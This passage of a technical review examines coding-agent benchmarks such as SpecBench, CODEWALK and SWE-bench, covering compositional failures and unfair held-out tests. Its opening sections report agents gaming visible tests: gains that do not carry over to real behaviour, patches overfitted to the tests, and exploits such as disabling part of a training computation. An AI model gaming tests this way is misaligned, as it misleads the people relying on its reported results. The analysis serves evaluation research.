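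The typical gap rose over time under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. Linear keeps every version, whether or not it is the best so far, so the rise under Linear can't come from the outer loop selecting versions that scored well by chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents keep adding fixes for individual features without improving the structure those features share. This fits the SQL example, where each further fix to a separate piece of code makes a common design harder to introduce.

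The group's earlier study found a clearer trend over its 100-step runs. Overall, the rates of visible gains without real gains were 73.8% on graphics-processor code and 46.8% on algorithm problems. For the 43 graphics-processor tasks, the gap between the share with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100. Visible gains increased much faster than real ones, and most of the real improvement seems to have come in the early steps.

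These percentages are not comparable with SpecBench's gap because they are shares of runs, whereas the gap is the difference between two pass rates of one program. For graphics-processor code, a run counted as reward hacking if the routine became faster on its own but the full training run did not, or if the full run failed. A real improvement can meet this condition. If a routine takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed makes the whole run only about 1% faster, which normal timing variation could hide. Some of the 73.8% may be real but negligible gains, though the study also reports actual exploits, such as turning off part of the training computation.

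The same study had the model review its own search for signs of exploitation, and the results depended strongly on when the review took place. On the graphics-processor tasks, a review after every improvement in the visible score cut the rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps worked almost as well, but reviewing after 10% or 20% had no benefit. On the algorithm problems, reviewing after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. That rise may be partly noise because there were only ten problems, but it doesn't support self-review as a general solution.

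In an older IBM study by Ahmed and colleagues, revising patches against a visible test raised the overfitting rate only from 21.8% to 25.5%, but the second figure covers all the patches, including those that passed at the first attempt. Among the 22 that passed only after revision, the rate was 64%. Code that passes only after revision therefore seems much less trustworthy than code that passes at the first attempt. Those 22 patches were also for harder problems, since the model had failed them at first, so revision is not the only possible reason for the high rate.

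Ahmed and colleagues then hid the test from the model and told it only whether its code passed. Fewer patches passed, but 13 of 18 still failed the real tests. When they gave the model the project's real tests, the reported overfitting rate was 5.8%. The real tests could then no longer serve as a hidden check, so the researchers instead counted patches that passed them but broke existing functions of the project. The drop from 25.5% to 5.8% therefore does not show how much overfitting the real tests prevented.

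The models in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are several generations old, so its percentages should not be taken as current. The same applies to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), which examined five repair agents running on models of that era. It found that fixes that had to pass more tests were less likely to be spurious, as one would expect if each additional test rules out some shortcuts.

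Longer searches can still improve results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) had agents build machine-learning models for 30 past data-science competitions. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, results peaked early and then declined, as earlier researchers had found. The team suspected noisy scoring, such as lucky splits of the data, so they fixed the scoring data in advance and hid its answers from the agents. The agents' average standing then rose from the 72nd percentile of human competitors after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. With self-reported scores, it stayed at about the 56th or 57th.

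Choosing the final model with data not used in the search made little difference, which suggests that the agents had hardly overfitted the search data. This conflicts with the six-model example from *cua-speedrun*, where the scoring was also fixed. The most likely explanation is the amount of feedback, since a tenth of a competition's data is usually much harder to fit by accident than results from six models.

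SpecBench uses a fixed set of visible tests, so the noise that Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed can explain little of its gap. Their search data and final test data also measured the same thing, whereas SpecBench's visible and held-out tests measure different things. A developer could apply their method by setting aside some single-feature tests and using them only to choose the final program. This would catch programs that passed the visible tests by luck or with a lookup table, but not programs whose features work only in isolation.

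## Failures that appear only when parts are combined

When every keyword of a SQL database passes its own test but a query that uses them together fails, the program has a fault. This does not establish that the model that wrote the program cannot combine features. The model might be able to make the keywords work together but have had no failing test to prompt it, or it might be unable to and would keep failing even after seeing the query. SpecBench's gap describes only the program, so assessing the model's ability requires tasks in which it can see the combination it is supposed to get right.

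### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave this weakness its usual name in 2022. They asked models of the GPT-3 family questions that needed two facts, and the models often failed even when they knew both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of question. In one task the model receives a book's title and must give the year its author was born. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the author is John Boyne and the answer is 1971. The compositionality gap counts only cases where the model gets both steps right when asked separately:

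compositionality gap = (both steps right, combined question wrong) / (both steps right)

The formula leaves out every case where a part failed, so the conjunction loss described earlier can't contribute to its result, although that loss can contribute to SpecBench's gap.

The compositionality gap shrank with model size, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of about the same age. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek's models, with a gap of 41% for the standard model and 31% for the reasoning model. These comparisons used 400 questions per model.

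The models without a reasoning phase had to go from the title to the year without first writing down the author's name. A coding agent can always write notes, or run half of a calculation and look at the result, so the 18% is a better guide to agents than the 49%, though the 18% comes from a model that is now old.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chains of simple string operations, then tested them on chains absent from the training data. Some models saw only the final output of each training chain, and others also saw the output of every step. In one set of experiments, each operation was a random substitution of letters, so every new chain computed a function that no training chain had computed. The models trained only on final outputs got none of these chains right, while the step-by-step models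 were nearly perfect on chains of the same length as those in training. The step-by-step models did worse when an operation appeared in positions or next to neighbours that had been rare for it in training.

The same experiments revealed a flaw in many tests of combination. Sorting a string's letters and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as doing the two steps in the other order, so a model that has learned one chain already has the answer to the other. When the test chains shared their overall effect with training chains in this way, the accuracy of the final-output models rose from near zero to between 70% and 80%. The models had only recognised a familiar function, though they appeared to be combining operations. Writers of software tests can make a similar mistake. Adding `HAVING COUNT(*) > 0` to a grouped SQL query changes nothing, because every group has at least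 one row, so a database that ignored HAVING would still pass the test.

### Several bugs in one file

The CODEWALK benchmark is much closer to a coding agent's ordinary work. Fang and colleagues took real bugs from open-source projects, each with the developers' fix and accompanying tests, and grouped bugs whose fixes changed the same file. For each group, they took the version of the project just before the earliest fix, which still had all the bugs, and added the tests for all of them. They kept a group only if every bug's tests failed on that version and all the tests passed after they applied the developers' fixes together.

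One two-bug task uses tabulate, a Python library that prints tables as text. One bug shifts the column headings when the user hides a named index, and the other produces spurious headings for an empty table. Both fixes edit the same function.

The agent gets the list of failing tests, which it can read and run as often as needed. It is told that there may be more than one bug, but not how many. It has 100 turns, 25 minutes and $1.50 to make every listed test pass. The agent can see all the tests that decide the result, so hidden requirements can't explain a drop in success from one bug to three.

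The expected rates below are the conjunction baseline, the one-bug rate squared or cubed.

| Model | One bug | Two bugs | Expected | Three bugs | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 67.2% | 43.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 8.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, often can't fix a single bug, and its success rate falls with additional bugs almost exactly as it would if each fix succeeded or failed independently. Kimi K3 scores 6 points below its independent-failure baseline on tasks with two bugs and 12 points below on tasks with three. With 200 one-bug, 200 two-bug and 168 three-bug tasks, the standard errors of those shortfalls are roughly 6 and 7 points, so chance could account for much of them.

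Only GPT-5.6-Sol's result is clear. It fixed all 200 single bugs but failed 27 of the two-bug tasks and 36 of the three-bug tasks. Its true success rate on single bugs could still be about 98.5%, but even at that rate it should have solved over 95% of the three-bug tasks. This strong model was given the failing tests, yet it failed about one in five tasks that combined bugs it can apparently always fix individually.

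Some of that may come from the tasks themselves. Only 11% of the candidate groups of three bugs passed the checks, compared with 74% of single bugs. Files with three suitable bugs may be longer or more tangled than the average file with one.

### What counts as interference

Fang and colleagues call a failure an interference error if the agent fixed each bug on its own but failed the joint task. Among failures where they had results for all the separate bugs, interference errors made up 100% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 39% of Kimi K3's and only 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's. They conclude that when models can fix the bugs individually, the main cause of failure is the combination of bugs rather than the difficulty of each one.

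The 100% follows from the definition, because a model that fixes every bug when it appears alone can fail a two-bug task only through interference. Its share would be 100% whether it failed one task or a hundred. The share could also rise from 8% to 100% without any change in how well the models combine repairs. If all three models failed 20% of the two-bug tasks whose bugs they could fix separately, and every task with a bug they couldn't fix, their interference shares would still differ widely.

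| One-bug rate | Tasks with both bugs fixable | Interference errors, share of all tasks | Interference errors, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.5% | 18.9% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 82.0% | 67.2% | 13.4% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

A weak model has so many ordinary failures that its interference errors are hard to distinguish. A fairer comparison would include only tasks whose bugs the model had fixed separately and report how often it failed to fix them together. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this equals its failure rate, about 14% with two bugs and 21% with three.

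The word "interference" also suggests that one repair spoils another, but the agent could fail for other reasons. It has to work out from a mixed list of failing tests how many bugs there are and which tests belong to each, a difficulty that Fang and colleagues list as a separate cause. It also has the same time and money for three bugs as for one, and a run that exceeds its limits counts as a failure. To isolate interference, one could give the agent the same number of bugs in unrelated files, with a similarly mixed list of failing tests and the same limits. If it did just as badly, the shared file would not be the cause.

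This result also may not carry over to SpecBench because every CODEWALK repair task passed a check that the developers' separate fixes work when applied together. An agent that repaired each bug as the developers did would solve the joint task without having to reconcile the repairs. In a database, however, correct code for JOIN and correct code for GROUP BY, each written for one table, won't produce a working query together unless both use the same record of columns. The repair tasks test whether an agent can do several jobs in one place, which is easier than doing jobs that depend on each other.

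### Proofs that have to fit together

In CODEWALK's proof tasks, the parts depend on each other. The tasks use Verus, which checks proofs that a Rust program meets its specification. Fang and colleagues chained functions with known proofs, so that each function's output became the next one's input. One chain takes the last character of each word in a list, then checks whether any of those characters is a z. The researchers then removed the proofs and the statements of what each function guarantees, and the model had to restore them. In a chain, each guarantee must be true and strong enough to justify the later calls.

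| Model | One function | Two | Expected | Three | Expected | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 88% | 35.0% | 83% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 77% | 57.9% | 68% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On tasks that combined three functions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 48 points below its baseline, the largest shortfall in the study for tasks with two or three parts. It also scored lower than Kimi K3 on these tasks, despite doing better on single functions, so performance on single functions was a poor predictor of performance on combinations. These results are the best evidence in CODEWALK that combining parts is difficult in itself.

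The set-up may exaggerate the problem. A model had at most ten rounds to repair a rejected proof, and each repair had to fit in 4,096 tokens. Every GPT-5.6-Sol proof that Verus rejected had used all ten rounds. Longer chains need longer answers, so the token limit may account for some of the failures, perhaps many of those at ten functions. With ten functions, GPT-5.6-Sol produced 19 proofs that Verus accepted, but none counted because they all left out required parts of the specification and so proved something easier than the task.

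Fang and colleagues write that accuracy drops more than separate failures would predict, but this isn't true in every one of their four settings. In one, models have to work out how a program's running time grows with its input. The answer for a chain can differ from the answer for any of its parts, because a step that takes time n log n takes n² log n if the previous step gives it n² items. GPT-5.6-Sol was right on 68.8% of these questions for single functions and 65.0% for chains of two, where separate failures would predict 47%. That prediction is unreliable here, because there are only seven possible answers and a mistake about one part may not change the final answer. Still, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3 lost little accuracy when combining two steps. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% to 3.8%, almost entirely because it ran out of time before answering.

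*Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had equally uneven results. The researchers chained existing coding problems and gave them to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. When the model had to translate Python functions into C, it succeeded 82% of the time with one function and 85% with three. When it had to fill in missing blocks of code, its success rate fell from 69% to 16%. Combining problems was hard only where the parts depended on each other. The model could translate each function separately, but to fill in a missing block it had to know how the surrounding code would use it.

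### From reused functions to growing features

Tests of whether models can build on their own code go back at least to *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper paired each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, with a harder one that reuses the original's solution, and the model had to solve both. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96.2% of the original problems but 76.2% of the new tasks, and most models lost 10 to 15 percentage points.

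Combining functions was only part of the added difficulty. The instructions for writing the new problems also required additional programming challenges, so a model could understand the first function, call it correctly and still fail on the rest. Showing o1-mini one worked example raised its score to 84.8%, which suggests that some of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the format.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for formal specifications, DafnyComp. They had Claude join functions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, into longer programs in which one function calls another. A model then has to write a specification for the whole program that a checker can verify, including conditions that no single function would need. Large commercial models did poorly. Much smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, did best. Yan and colleagues had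 trained them for this kind of work, mostly on programs of one or two functions.

In the *FeatureArc* benchmark, agents extend a feature stage by stage, combining its parts gradually. Averaged over ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs. Even the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

Most of this fall comes from needing several stages to succeed in a row. When all the earlier stages had passed, the next one passed 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the first stage, so extending correct code was no harder than starting, though the runs that got that far also had easier tasks or better agents on average. The mean task has 3.6 stages, and 0.627 × 0.701^2.6 is about 25%, close to the observed 28.5%. Mistakes also persisted because nobody told the agents when a stage had failed. Earlier defects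 at least partly caused 72.9% of the failures in later stages.

*FeatureArc* also reports that 7.3% of the runs in which every stage passed its own tests for new behaviour failed the tests of the whole feature. This figure comes closer to measuring failures of combination alone. It is far below the gaps in SpecBench, but each stage's tests already exercised code that built on the earlier stages, so an agent that passed them had shown that much of the combination worked.

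### Letting agents see combined tests

If SpecBench's agents could combine features but didn't because the visible tests didn't require it, adding combined tests to the visible suite should improve their held-out results. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests in which several features interact, then added more that were about as difficult as the held-out ones. They kept the held-out suite the same.

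The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the feedback, and can widen the gap when the features are hard to combine. On this view, wider test coverage only helps an agent reach the limit of its existing ability.

The SQL result fits the first half of this reading. An agent that can repair its database after seeing a combined query fail had the ability to combine keywords. The evidence is thin, though, because the drop is only about three of the 11 held-out tests, and fewer if the visible score also fell.

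The compiler result is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the agent struggled with a larger set of tests that made conflicting demands on tightly connected code. Struggling with the visible tests would lower the visible score, which alone would narrow the gap. For the gap to widen, the held-out score must have fallen further than the visible one, or the visible score must have risen. A higher visible score could even mean that the compilers improved. A compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero, so the average gap would grow if the extra tests led to fewer of those and more that passed 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones.

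It could also be chance. Gaps on the C compiler task ranged from 0 to 99 points under a single search strategy. If the standard deviation is 30 points and each condition had five runs, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of

30 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 19 points

and a rise of 25 would be unremarkable.

Claude's C Compiler, which Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, is direct evidence that one of the models could handle combinations of C features. It passed over 97% of SpecBench's combined tests that use valid programs. These tests include reading a field of a structure inside a loop that also does arithmetic on pointers. The developers had worked against more than 900 test programs, many of which mix features, and had far more time than a SpecBench run allows. The combinations may well be hard for an agent that has an hour or two and 46 short tests, but that difficulty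 would reflect the working conditions as much as the model.

For the tasks where nothing changed, Zhao and colleagues infer that the combinations are hard to implement. The earlier split of the gap pointed instead to agents that fitted the added tests without making other combinations work. Running a stronger model on the same tasks with the same added tests could show which explanation is right. If the combinations are too hard for the current agents, the stronger model should pass more of both the visible and the held-out combined tests. If the agents were fitting the examples, a stronger model might pass all the visible tests and still fail some of the held-out ones.

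The experiment suggests that missing feedback plays a role in one task, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the others. Supporting the claim that capability matters more than coverage would require separate visible and held-out scores, from enough runs to distinguish a 25-point difference from noise.

### Whether practice on combinations helps

If models fail at combinations because they have had little practice, training should help. Fang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B. They had the model attempt each training task eight times, kept at most one successful attempt per task, and trained the model further on those successes. They did this first with single bugs, then added pairs and finally triples. The results below are for bugs in projects the model had not trained on, with the conjunction baseline in brackets.

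| Training tasks | One bug | Two bugs | Three bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 18.3% (19.9%) | 7.4% (8.9%) |
| Single bugs | 63.4% | 42.7% (40.2%) | 8.7% (25.5%) |
| Single bugs, pairs and triples | 66.9% | 52.4% (44.8%) | 12.5% (29.9%) |

Training on single bugs alone more than doubled the model's success rate on pairs, roughly as its improved single-bug rate would predict, but left its success rate on triples almost unchanged. Before training, the model's failures on triples looked like the result of ordinary failures on individual bugs. After training, it failed on triples much more often than its single-bug failures would explain, as with GPT-5.6-Sol.

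These results are limited evidence because there were only 53 test tasks across all three levels, and a few unusually hard triples would be enough to produce the low scores in the last column. The results also do not show that practice on combinations caused the improvement in the final row. Each stage continued training the previous stage's model, so the model that saw pairs and triples had also had more training. A fair comparison would give another copy of the model the same amount of extra practice on single bugs.

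*OMEGA* (2025) studied reinforcement learning on maths problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of answer that succeed more likely. Training on separate skills raised accuracy on those skills, often to above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. They carried over somewhat when the skills were closely related and the model had practised both enough.

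Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer in a game where the player combines several numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on and used types of expression they had not seen. Difficulty depended on how the parts of an expression fit together as well as how many there were. The models learned balanced expressions, which split the calculation into similar halves, before long one-sided ones, and some one-sided types stayed unreliable.

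Training on combinations has worked better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

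Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five calculations. Those whose earlier training had included some two-part examples improved a great deal. The rest did not improve at all, even though they could do each calculation separately. Yuan and colleagues had found earlier, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict but does not resolve it.

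Yu and colleagues' older results show a similar pattern to those in *OMEGA*. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers raised one Qwen model's score by 26.8 points on the original HumanEval problems, but by only 8.5 points on the problems that reuse a solution. Training that mostly rewards completing small pieces of work seems to improve performance most on those pieces.

None of these experiments involved designing a whole program, and most used small models on arithmetic or short puzzles. They still make it less likely that weakness at combination is a fixed limit of language models. They also suggest that this weakness might persist in coding agents if the tests used to reward them in training check one function or one bug at a time, because the agents would then get little practice in making twenty features share a design. It is not public whether the models in SpecBench were trained this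 way.

### Faults that need several conditions in human software

Human programmers also write code that fails only when two conditions occur together. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions must hold at once for a fault to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two.

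Kuhn and his colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA and compared them with earlier collections. Most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, 97% involved faults that testing every pair of settings would have found. For an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70% of failures. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* a maximum of six conditions across thousands of failure reports.

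This makes combinations much more practical to test than their number suggests. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10^20 possible configurations, but Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers every pair of values with 180 tests, because each test includes 190 pairs. Covering every combination of values for any four settings takes perhaps 20,000 tests. But testing pairs is not always enough. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests exposed over 80% of two classes of fault, but only about half of the faults in the planning engine and the interfaces.

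The number of conditions needed to trigger a fault depends on how the program was tested beforehand. Most human faults need a single condition, while SpecBench's SQL program failed only on combined queries, but this difference doesn't show that people write better-connected programs than agents do. The agent had already removed every fault that its single-keyword tests could find, so the remaining faults had to involve something else. A programmer who stopped as soon as the same 15 tests passed might leave much the same faults. Zhao and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks under the agents' conditions, and the student programs in the 2015 repair study show that people overfit too.

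It would be useful to repeat Kuhn's count on programs written by agents. The toy query that failed with JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING still fails without HAVING but passes without JOIN, so the fault needs two features, JOIN and GROUP BY. A researcher could reduce each failed SpecBench test in the same way. If most failures needed only two features, visible tests covering every pair would give agents nearly all the feedback they lack. Twenty features have only 190 pairs, and a single test can cover many of them. If most failures needed four or five features at once, there would be too many combinations for test writers to cover, and developers would have to rely on the model to get the shared design right without being shown where it fails.

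## Held-out tests that ask for something new

A program whose features all work together can still fail a held-out test that requires behavior the specification never settled. In that case, the gap comes from the benchmark's design, and better engineering by the agent would not reliably close it. The only way to tell whether a gap has this cause or arose because the agent wrote the code one feature at a time is to compare the tests with the specification.

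Three possible tests of the toy SQL database differ in what they demand of a developer.

| Held-out test | What the specification requires | Should a faithful developer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM employees` must return Ana, Ben and Cleo in that order | The three names, in any order | Not necessarily |
| A query on a column that doesn't exist must end in an error | An error, although no visible test checks for it | Yes |
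| A query on a missing table must print exactly "no such table: staff" | An error message, with no set wording | Not necessarily |

A correct program could return Cleo first, or print "unknown table staff". If four of 20 held-out queries depended on an order that the specification didn't set, a correct program that used a different order would score 100% on the visible tests and 80% on the held-out ones. The missing-column test is different because the developer had the rule in writing. A program that fails it is wrong, but the fault doesn't come from combining features.

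*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, states the principle that a benchmark may hide its test instances but not its requirements. If a specification requires support for JSON and CSV, a hidden test can fairly use an unfamiliar JSON file, but not a file in a third format such as YAML.

No specification covers everything, so test designers also need a rule for what developers should infer. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) imagine several competent developers who know the project and have read the task description, but not the tests or the original solution. Each writes a correct solution, and the tests are fair if all of these solutions pass. By this rule, a test may require a standard type of exception, which a careful reader would infer, but not an exact message that the description leaves open. In one task from the web framework Django, a date field crashed when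 a user submitted an enormous year, and the only stated requirement was to stop the crash. The hidden test required the field to return the string "0-0-0". A developer who stopped the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would have failed the test.

Combined tests are especially prone to this problem, because a specification can define two features fully and still leave open what they do together. Suppose it defines NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, as unequal to everything, including another NULL, and GROUP BY as grouping rows with equal values. Read literally, these rules put two employees with no department in separate groups when a query groups by department, but standard SQL puts them in one. A held-out test that requires one group is fair if the specification refers to standard SQL, and doubtful otherwise. SpecBench's premise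 that the held-out tests add no requirements therefore holds only if each specification determines the result of every interaction its tests use.

### Claude's C Compiler

On SpecBench's C compiler task, Claude's C Compiler passed 45 of 46 visible tests (97.8%) and 249 of 299 held-out tests (83.3%), a gap of 14.5 points.

The held-out suite contains 88 tests that combine features in valid programs, 150 valid programs from the GCC torture suite, and 61 invalid programs that the compiler must reject. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap almost entirely to the invalid programs. The compiler silently accepted code that passed three arguments to a function that takes two, defined the same variable twice, or used `break` outside any loop.

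The paper doesn't break the 50 failures down by group, but it reports that the compiler passed over 97% of the "composition" tests that use valid programs. That figure may cover all 238 valid programs or only the 88 combined tests. If it covers only the 88, the torture tests should add no failures, since the compiler passes that whole suite. The table assumes the most failures on valid programs that "over 97%" allows.

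| | 97% covers all 238 valid programs | 97% covers the 88 combined tests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs failed | 7 | 2 |
| Rejection tests failed, of 61 | 43 | 48 |
| Held-out score without the rejection tests | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Gap without the rejection tests | 0.8 points | −1.3 points |

If the figure covers all 238, the 43 rejection failures account for 14.4 points (43/299) of the held-out loss, and the other seven account for 2.3. The compiler also lost 2.2 points on the visible tests, and subtracting these gives the published gap of 14.5. Without the rejection tests, the gap almost disappears under either reading, since a single visible test is worth 2.2 points.

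Zhao and colleagues agree that these "are not composition failures", but argue that the C language requires compilers to reject invalid programs, so the compiler lacks a core function. Its developers had used the torture suite during development, which checks that valid programs give the right output but not that invalid ones produce errors. Zhao and colleagues think the case supports SpecBench's design, because the held-out tests exposed a weakness that the developers' own tests had missed.

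Zhao and colleagues are right that the compiler is faulty. The C standard requires a compiler to report a misplaced `break`, but it does not require the compiler to reject the program. A compiler that printed a warning and then compiled the program would satisfy the standard on this point, but it would not produce the compile error that they list as the expected behaviour.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the gap, because it relies on the specification of the C language, while SpecBench's premise is about the specification given to the agent. If the task's own specification requires error detection, the 61 tests are fair, like the missing-column test in the SQL example. If it only asks for a compiler for C programs, a developer would have to infer the requirement from what compilers normally do. That inference is reasonable, but SpecBench states a stricter standard, that the specification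 mandates every combination tested.

SpecBench's held-out suite is supposed to test combinations of features, but the rejection tests, even if they are fair, test only error detection. A program that consists of a misplaced `break`, for example, only tests whether the compiler rejects it. The visible tests must barely cover error detection, because this compiler failed most of the rejection tests but only one visible test. The 61 tests therefore belong with the unseen single-feature tests in the earlier split of the gap.

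The developers of Claude's C Compiler also never used SpecBench's visible tests during development, so the 14.5-point gap cannot come from fitting the compiler to them. The gap is the difference between the finished compiler's scores on two outside sets of tests, one of which covers a topic that the other leaves out.

The rejection tests explain much less of the gaps in SpecBench's ordinary runs. They can lower a compiler's score by at most about 20 points. The median gap among AIDE runs on this task was 55 points, so most of a gap that size must come from something else. Zhao and colleagues could separate the two causes by reporting separate held-out scores for valid and invalid programs.

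### Names and paths the description leaves out

Tests taken from an existing project often depend on details of that project's own code. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls this a specification-oracle gap. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. The paper audits *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark drawn from the version histories of software projects. Its agents carry out a sequence of milestones, which are groups of related changes that build on earlier ones.

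Ding's static audit examines the tests without running them. For each scored test, it classifies every name, file path and fixed value the test depends on. Suppose a test imports a function called `merge_rows` from the file `engine/join.py`. If the description gives both names, or an agent could infer them, the dependency is harmless. If the description only requests support for joins, an agent might reasonably call the function `join_tables` and put it in another file. The test would then fail at the import, before checking any behaviour. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the audit's flags were correct, and it caught 92.9% of the cases it should have flagged.

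Of the 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on an unstated name or path that an agent could not infer. Ding then compared results from 35 published runs. Build units (the parts of a project whose tests compile together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one.

The affected units might also have been harder in other ways, so Ding tested the effect of the names directly. Withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the unit's tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases, so a wrong name can be enough to fail an otherwise correct solution. If the comparison units are a fair guide, 51.6% of runs on the affected units would have passed without the hidden dependencies, but only 19.4% passed with them. On that estimate, the dependencies turned about three in five potential successes into failures.

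The ranking of the agents remained stable when Ding removed the affected tests, although scores shifted within individual projects. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, which a model might do from memory. A stable ranking helps someone choose between agents, but it does not show that the size of a gap is accurate. If unstated requirements added 10 points to every agent's gap in SpecBench, the ranking would stay the same, but every gap would be 10 points too high.

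Ding also examined four other benchmarks, and the problem seemed to depend on how they were built. It affected a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none where designers had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. SpecBench's stub code names the required functions, which removes one common source of trouble. Its use of the GCC torture suite needs more care, because some of the suite's programs rely on GCC's own extensions to C, which a compiler written from the C standard alone would have no reason to support.

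### How many tasks have unfair tests

In February 2026 OpenAI reported serious flaws in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it had audited, or 59.4%. It chose those 138 from the benchmark's 500 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but flaws of this kind are probably rarer among tasks that o3 could solve.

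Of the 82 tasks, 49 had tests that enforced details of the original solution, 26 had tests for functions missing from the description, and seven had other problems. One task concerned Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its diagrams had to show the types that programmers declare. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the description, so a working solution without a function of that name failed on import. Another task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems. The tests covered all three, although only one was in the description. Models often fixed that one and failed on the other two.

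SWE-Bench Pro did no better when OpenAI audited it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal in noise in coding evaluations* starts from all 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automated filter flagged for closer review. Agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI rounds these figures to about 30%, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

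One of OpenAI's four categories of broken tasks covers tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Weak held-out tests would make a SpecBench gap too small, and overly strict ones would make it too large. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% and attributed it to ambiguous descriptions and overly narrow tests.

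Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. They had two language models from different companies apply their fairness rule and flagged a task when both models judged it unfair. On tasks that other evidence had already classified, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

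Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening can make a test too weak. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of previously failed patches passed.

An unstated requirement also does no harm if every agent meets it, which can happen because agents share many habits with the programmers whose code they learned from. The four fair tasks that the judges wrongly flagged did require specific choices, such as a fixed order for a list without duplicates, but nearly all the top submissions made those choices.

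These rates don't apply directly to SpecBench, which has different tasks and longer specifications. They do show that expert screening can miss the problem. Before SWE-bench Verified was released, three engineers had reviewed every task to remove unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

### What a reference program proves

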